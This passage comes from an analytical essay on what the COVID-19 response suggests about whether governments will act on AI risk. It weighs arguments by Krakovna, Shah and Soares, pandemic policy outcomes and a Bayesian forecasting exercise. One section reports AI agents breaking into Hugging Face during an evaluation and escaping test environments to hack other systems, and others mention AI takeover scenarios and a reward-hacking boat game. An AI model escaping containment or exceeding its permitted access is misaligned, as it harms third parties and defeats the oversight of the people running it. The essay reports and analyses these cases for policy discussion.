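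He concluded that even a short warning could help far more than past performance suggests, if it is long enough for people to become frightened. If he is right, a slow takeoff has an advantage that Krakovna's argument leaves out, though an unreliable one. One commenter asked how slow the takeoff would have to be for the panic to come at a useful moment, and nobody has a good answer. Another thought the panic would come when AI needed only ten to a hundred times more computing power to become superintelligent. A ban on larger training runs would then delay superintelligence by a few years at most, because researchers could get the same gain from better algorithms.

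Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who had worked on COVID-19, wrote in *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022) that lessons from the pandemic could carry over to an AI crisis that lasts weeks or years, in which governments have some role, the risk is at least partly visible and the public is involved. Those lessons would be much less useful if an AI escaped and took over within hours.

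### Sleepwalk bias and self-interest

Years before the pandemic, the philosopher Stefan Schubert had described the forecasters' mistake as "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to assume that people will walk into a disaster without trying to stop it. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution, and many people expected nobody to fix the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that threatened failures in 2000. Schubert argued that forecasters make this mistake because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because they tend to confuse predicting what will happen with warning what will happen if nobody acts. On 9 March 2020, an economist friend of his used the idea to predict that most rich countries would avoid very high mortality, but only by taking drastic measures.

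The bias is hard to demonstrate, because anyone can collect examples on either side. Commenters answered Schubert with climate change and the collapse of major fisheries, disasters that people saw coming and did not prevent. He claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. He also listed conditions that make it more likely: the catastrophe comes too fast, people cannot tell whether it will come at all, voters care more about something else, the parties are in conflict or leave the work to each other, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. He suggested that general AI might be a danger that people cannot be sure of in time.

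A commenter on Martin's post raised what may be the most serious difficulty. Staying at home in March 2020 protected the person who stayed at home, and the commenter argued that forecasters had failed to predict only that other people would reach the same selfish conclusion a few weeks after them. The commenter thought this also explained why governments had done so little in January and February, and why nobody should count on a similar response to risks with a different structure. Restraint in building AI does have a different structure, because a company that stops bears the whole cost itself and is no safer if a competitor carries on.

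But selfishness does not explain everything that happened. Young people gave up a good deal even though their own risk was low, and many governments required them to. States may also have selfish reasons to restrain AI. Martin quoted a pre-pandemic interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill considered a United States that cared only about its own 300 million people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 3 million of them on average. At roughly $10 million a life, about the figure American agencies use, that is worth $30 trillion. But a government would spend that much only if it believed in the risk, and it would also have to stop other countries from building the same system.

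### Soares's argument about reform

The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect wears off, so dangers that return, or that a late reaction cannot contain, call for reform in quieter times. Kulveit was fairly hopeful about such reform. He pointed out that crises make previously unthinkable policies possible, as COVID-19 did with closed borders and unconditional payments to much of the population, and that the people who benefit are those who already have a proposal prepared.

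Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, argued in 2022 that the world had already wasted the pandemic as a "warning shot", a smaller disaster or near miss that shows a larger one is possible. Early in 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risk, as practice for AI. He reasoned that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people, it would not manage the much harder coordination that AI requires. Governments fund much of this research, and in his view only a handful of researchers really want it. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it will lead to catastrophe is murkier. By his account, people had tried hard for more than a year and achieved "approximately nothing".

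Several people replied that governments do sometimes act sensibly on a threat, even before it has hurt anyone. They cited the repair of the Y2K bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the American programme that helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. A defender of Soares answered that Soares had never denied this. Soares's argument, the defender said, was that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a plan that relies on governments needs them to do better than they ever have. On this view, the pandemic showed that outsiders could not get governments to improve that much.

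A British commenter drew the opposite impression from the pandemic, that influencing policy was easy and neglected, and asked what the great effort had consisted of. Another wrote that campaigners outside this community expect a major reform to take six to ten years and several failures, which would make 2022 too early to judge.

Soares had some sympathy for another reply, that advisers who understood the risks were too junior in 2020 and would have more influence in twenty years. But he doubted that good advisers make much difference, and said that anyone relying on this reply had to explain why advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021. The reply is also of little use to people who expect general AI within a few years.

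### Gain-of-function research since 2022

One commenter asked Soares whether he would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. Governments did not, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for such research. Officials had 120 days to write a permanent policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Reason (2025) reported that September that they had missed the deadline. The policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly fifteen months after the order, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

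The new rules are strict. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for experiments that could seriously harm society and are likely to produce any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. An independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

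As of early December 2026, the system is incomplete. The agencies' guidance was due in mid-November, and universities have until mid-January to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the new reviews are running. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology said it would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

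So "approximately nothing" is no longer true of the United States. But Soares had asked for global coordination, and the policy only encourages other countries to stop. It also does not ban privately funded work in the United States, which a working group is still considering. It is hard to say how much of the change is due to the pandemic. The Obama administration had already paused some of this research in 2014, and Reason noted that fears of such research causing a pandemic through a laboratory accident were once mainstream, though arguments about the origin of COVID-19 have polarised the subject. The pandemic probably made a ban easier to pass, but it also tied the ban to one side of a political dispute.

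### The Pandemic Agreement and preparedness money

International reform has gone more slowly. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty, on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. But it cannot take effect until countries agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. The annex is meant to get samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens to laboratories quickly, and to give the countries that supply them a fair share of the resulting vaccines and drugs.

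Negotiators have been stuck on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) since July 2025. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that African countries insist that access and benefit sharing go ahead together. They have proposed that each country or region keep control of its own samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before they get access. On 13 November 2026 the member states promised to finish in time for the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

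The record on money is mixed. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* compares what governments announced with what they delivered:

- The Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness. Congress did not pass the plan, and about $770 million came of it, less than 1%.
- The European Union promised its new health emergency authority about €4.5 billion for 2022–2027. The yearly sums in the post add up to roughly €3.6 billion so far, although the post itself gives a total of €3.28 billion.
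- Donors pledged $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries to prepare, and paid in $3.1 billion.

The post treats all this as forgetting. Commenters objected that one of the three promises had been kept, another was mostly on schedule, and Congress had never made the third, American one. The last point suggests there was little political demand for preparedness even during the pandemic. Others pointed out that some of the most useful reforms, such as allowing trials that deliberately infect volunteers, cost almost nothing.

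Still, the American figure is very low by Alexander's rule for precautions. The post puts the value of the health Americans lost at around $5 trillion. If another such loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, preventing it would be worth up to $50 billion a year.

More recent signs are mostly bad. By early 2026 the Pandemic Fund (2026) had awarded $1.4 billion in grants across 128 countries, but applicants had asked for more than six times the money available. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts global health funding and crisis preparedness while raising defence spending, though members of parliament are resisting. In May, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concluded that the world is no safer from pandemics than before. The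 board's explanation, quoted in Scientific American, was that "reforms have not kept pace with rising pandemic risk".

Soares was therefore too pessimistic about what one government might eventually do, but closer to the truth about cooperation between governments. The American ban required a president willing to withhold federal funding, while the annex requires countries with opposed interests to agree on terms. An agreement to limit AI would probably be more like the annex.

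### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Kulveit had listed a similar scenario in 2022, in which a narrow AI system for cybersecurity causes a major disaster and then "world reacts". Authorities did react to the Hugging Face incident, though it was much smaller than the disaster he described.

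California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that month that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

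These are attempts to apply existing law. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, but the EU's AI Act had set that date in 2024, well before the break-in. The American state laws also have earlier origins. California's has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dates from 2025. In the same month as the break-in, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring independent audits, which the legislature had already passed. None of these rules is evidence that a warning shot brings reform, although the incident may affect how strictly officials enforce them.

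Five months is little time to pass new legislation, given that the American order on gain-of-function research took more than five years. The incident is also a weak test of Martin's effect, because it gave ordinary people no reason to fear for their own safety. A better test of Soares's claim will be whether governments close the gaps the incident exposed. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the EU would have to change the law to cover it, just as the United States would need a new law to stop privately funded gain-of-function research.

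## How good the comparison is, and how far it should change a forecast

Rohin Shah thought it quite likely that institutions had failed on a large scale in 2020, but he doubted that a slow AI takeoff would be similar enough to the pandemic for them to fail in the same way.

### Shah's objections

The pandemic caused problems that nobody had recent experience of. In earlier outbreaks, a country short of masks could buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country wanted them at once. Shah expected AI to be different. He thought the causes of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended, would stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, even though the effects would get far worse. In one early case, researchers trained a program to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting turbo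 boosts instead of finishing the race. If the causes stay the same, researchers can study them in toy cases like this one and fix them before the effects become serious.

The LessWrong user Raemon was surprised that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a pandemic. Shah explained that he meant what people will know about two years before the point of no return, when they will already have learned the main causes from weaker systems. Raemon also said that the worst failures of early 2020 involved straightforward problems that experts already understood, so novelty didn't excuse them. Shah agreed and edited his comment to say so.

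Shah himself also noted that what people learn from the boat depends on how broadly they describe the problem. "This program circles on this level" is too narrow to help with anything else, while "AI systems sometimes don't benefit people" is so broad that solving it would solve everything. Health agencies drew too narrow a lesson from SARS.

Shah also thought institutions would have more time to respond to AI. By his count, most took about two months to act on COVID, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick in a takeoff that lasts years. He conceded that institutions may never switch into emergency mode without a sudden crisis, and that warning signs may prompt action that doesn't address the risk of extinction. Krakovna, replying to a different commenter, thought the 2020 response was most informative about a takeoff lasting months. She thought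 a slow takeoff was more like the years before 2020, when governments could have prepared. They had nearly seventeen years after SARS and used them poorly, so extra time alone is not very reassuring.

Finally, developers can keep a dangerous AI system from ever being deployed, whereas nobody can stop new diseases from appearing. Shah said he too would be pretty pessimistic if the plan were to notice failures in powerful systems and then mobilise institutions quickly. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics by limiting contact with wild animals that carry viruses and making laboratories safer. Shah accepted that this makes pandemics rarer, but he was unsure whether society had done badly at prevention, given what it knew beforehand.

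This objection is strong, but it assumes that the danger starts when a company releases a system. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. If a system can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it, a decision not to deploy it may come too late.

Shah offered one more argument, though he didn't believe it himself. COVID-19 killed only a fraction of the people it could have killed, so a crude extrapolation would predict that society will prevent the worst effects of AI but suffer some pretty bad ones, far short of extinction. He meant this as an answer to people who extrapolate just as crudely from society's failures. It works as an answer to them but is less convincing as a forecast, because every infection a government prevents is a gain, while a half-successful attempt to keep control of a superhuman system may be no better than a failed one.

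### How people feel each threat

Another commenter told Krakovna that AI would be harder to ignore than the virus. It took months of careful data to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu, but the commenter argued that in a slow takeoff AI would be doing much of the economy's work, and people would notice it the way they notice cars. Krakovna agreed that people would notice AI but doubted they would conclude that far more powerful systems were coming. She expected that even if every home had a robot, some people would say theirs had never tried to take over the world.

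In March 2020, leaders, journalists and the public all realised that the virus was the main thing happening in the world. In *What will March 2020 for AI look like?* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked an audience at a forecasting conference what would produce the same realisation about AI. He thought it possible that nothing would, since people had talked excitedly about self-driving cars for years and then mostly stopped once the cars arrived.

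One difference raised in the discussion was that the pandemic required something of everyone from the first day. People had to stay at home and expected to catch the virus. AI at first requires nothing of the average citizen. An audience member added that companies have a reason to release AI in small steps, so that no single step provokes a reaction.

The other large difference is that people profit from AI. When someone suggested that governments would contain AI if they thought it as deadly as Ebola, Patel answered that no country gains an economic advantage from an Ebola outbreak, but the first to build general AI might. Experts also roughly agree on how deadly Ebola is, while their estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. Both points suggest a weaker response to AI than to COVID-19. But people do not always respond even to a danger they can see. A doctor who had worked in a New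 York emergency room at the peak of the pandemic told the meeting that plenty of people still went out and ignored the rules, even though probably everyone in the city knew somebody who had died.

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, thought the moment of realisation was close. In *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he compared February 2026 to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence came from his own work, where he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished software. In the version Fortune published, he describes the danger as mainly to people's jobs and advises readers to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI, build up savings and be careful about debt. This advice is for individuals,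 who could follow all of it without making AI any safer, whereas Krakovna had asked whether institutions would act in time.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan objected to the comparison because COVID-19 cases could not grow exponentially for ever in a world of 8 billion people, and eventually levelled off. He expected AI to reach ordinary life through a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. This objection is weak, because cases levelled off much too late to spare anyone the decisions of March 2020. His stronger objection is that anyone could catch the virus, whereas AI will change some jobs drastically while people in others barely notice. Fear brought infections down in 2020 because so many people were frightened at once. AI may not cause such widespread fear if programmers lose their jobs years before surgeons have any reason to worry.

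Chilson and Frazier (2026), two policy analysts who favour light regulation, objected in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right* that an essay on AI that opens with a deadly pandemic is bound to spread fear. They wrote that many people already fear AI and that legislators feel pressure to clamp down on it as a result. If so, public fear is already influencing governments more than Krakovna's argument would suggest.

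### The votes on data centers

Patel guessed in 2024 that the average person would think technology companies were about to make a lot of money by automating people's jobs, while driving up their energy bills. They would not be thinking about who controls a superhuman intelligence.

The American elections of 3 November 2026 suggest he was right, at least about the bills. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported on nearly 40 ballot measures in ten states about data centers, the buildings that house AI computers. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77% of voters opposed data centers. Citizens, rather than elected officials, had started more than half of the measures. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Betz (2026), in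 *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, listed land use, local control and the speed of AI construction among voters' other concerns.

The reaction extended beyond the local level. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, quotes a report of a nationwide poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. The poll combined the two, so we can't tell how many of these voters cared about AI itself. Krakovna had not considered a reaction like this one, and it happened without a catastrophe.

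But local opposition to data centers is aimed at a different problem from the risk of losing control of AI. A company could win over many of these voters by paying for its own power and cutting its pollution, which would do nothing about that risk. A member of Patel's audience had worried that anger over the economic effects would draw attention away from the larger problem. A company that loses a vote in one town can also build in another, and some of the votes were only advisory, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% said no. Towns that are happy with data centers probably didn't hold votes, so the 77% does not describe the whole country. Still, if enough places refuse, AI development may slow down, and safety researchers would gain time.

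### The opposite lesson

So far "failure" has meant that governments did too little, too late, but many people remember the pandemic as a time when governments did too much. The Princeton scholars Macedo and Lee defend a version of this view in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025) and summarised it in Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?*. Before 2020, many pandemic planners doubted that closing schools and businesses would save many lives, and expected the closures to harm children and poor families most. A 2019 WHO report advised against closing borders, tracing contacts or quarantining exposed people under any circumstances, but within months governments around the world were doing all three.

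Macedo and Lee also object to how officials treated people who disagreed. In October 2020, three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed that people at low risk return to normal life while governments protected those at high risk. Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called the three scientists "fringe" in an email and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down". According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), Macedo blames some of this on a "wartime framing".

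Their main evidence that the restrictions did little is a comparison of American states. Democratic governors kept stay-at-home orders in place for 73 days on average, and Republican governors for 28. Yet by April 2021, when all adults could get a vaccine, deaths per person barely differed between Democratic and Republican states. By January 2023, mortality was nearly 30% higher in Republican-leaning states, where fewer people had been vaccinated.

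The feedback Martin described is one reason to be careful with this comparison. If frightened people stay at home whatever their governor orders, states with different rules will have similar death tolls, even if staying at home saves many lives. Wendy Parmet, in *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026), adds that infections cross state lines and that Macedo and Lee do not seem to have allowed for how far people obeyed the rules. She cites a study that linked restrictions to fewer deaths over the first two years. In a reply to their critics, Macedo and Lee said they had never claimed that the restrictions achieved nothing, only that the benefits remain unproven.

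Parmet, a public health lawyer, helped write an open letter that the book criticises. She concedes that experts made mistakes and calls it troubling that Collins and his colleague Anthony Fauci tried to quell the debate. But she disputes that experts were in charge. Governors set the rules, and by the summer of 2020 most of them held views closer to the Declaration's than to its critics'.

Roger Bate, writing for the Brownstone Institute, applies to AI the view that governments overreached during the pandemic. He argues that slowing or halting AI would require giving power to governments, the institutions he now trusts least to use it with restraint and then give it back. He fears that talk of what a terrorist or a rogue state might build will be used to justify permanent emergency control over computing, research and information. Companies, he thinks, are at least constrained by lawsuits,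 competitors and their reputations.

The pandemic supports Bate only in part. Most American stay-at-home orders ended within weeks or months, although the federal public health emergency lasted more than three years, according to Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025). Lawsuits also offer little protection against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, and competition is a large part of why companies might cut corners. But Bate is right that a bad response to AI could be harsh. Officials who ignore the problem for years and then panic could impose severe but useless controls, so anyone forecasting whether society "responds" to AI has to specify what would count as a good response.

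### The size of the update

Under Bayes' rule, how far the pandemic should change a forecast depends on two likelihoods: the chance that society would have failed as it did over COVID-19 if it is going to respond to AI in time, and the chance if it is not. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a forecaster starts out 50% confident that society will respond to AI in time, and puts the two likelihoods at 60% and 90%. The new probability is

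(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40%.

A forecaster who starts at 20% ends at 0.12 ÷ 0.84, or about 14%. Neither moves very far, because on these numbers a failure was likely either way. Other likelihoods give other answers:

| Chance of a COVID-like failure if society will respond to AI in time | Chance if it will not | A 50% forecast becomes | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
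| 30% | 90% | 25% | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 14% |
| 70% | 80% | 47% | 18% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 20% |

Each difference between the pandemic and AI brings the two likelihoods closer together, which makes the pandemic response weaker evidence. If technology companies will make the important decisions about AI, for example, then the quality of a society's health agencies is a poor guide to how well it will handle AI. This is true even of differences that make AI look more dangerous. The profits from AI are a good reason to start with a lower probability that society will handle it well, but they also make the pandemic less informative.

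Krakovna's argument from the easier case to the harder one has the opposite effect. If AI tests the same abilities as a pandemic, but harder, then a society that can cope with AI should rarely fail to handle a pandemic. The first likelihood might then be 30%, and a 50% forecast would fall to 25%. Much of the disagreement between Krakovna and Shah is about whether AI is a harder version of the same test or a different test.

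A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence several times. The United States failed at testing, Britain locked down late, and health agencies in several countries were slow to recommend masks. Suppose each failure was 60% likely in a society that will respond to AI in time and 90% likely in one that won't. If the forecaster treats the three as independent, a 50% forecast that society will respond in time falls to about 23%. But if officials' fear of blame caused all three, the first failure already made the other two likely, and the forecast should stay much closer to 40%. Successes should also change the forecast. If Operation Warp Speed was one and a half times as likely in a society that will respond in time as in one that won't, it cancels one of the failures.

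A member of Patel's audience doubted that the exercise was worth much. He said that base rates need a track record, and that one event that only partly resembles AI does not provide one. He advised forecasters to talk to people in government and build a model of how they work that explains several past events. Another replied that people who know little about government have few better ways to predict how it will act in an emergency than to look at what it did in the last one.

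Some people inferred a great deal from the pandemic. One commenter on Krakovna's post noted that the median European country had more than ten times as many deaths per person as the best performers, such as Taiwan, and took this to explain why nobody has found alien civilisations. The commenter reasoned that a species builds a civilisation when it is only just able to, and then cannot cope with what comes next. Krakovna barely changed her own estimate because, given what she already thought of institutions, the response only mildly surprised her. Wei Dai was already pessimistic, and said the pandemic mostly gave him a clearer picture of how coordination and institutions are likely to fail.
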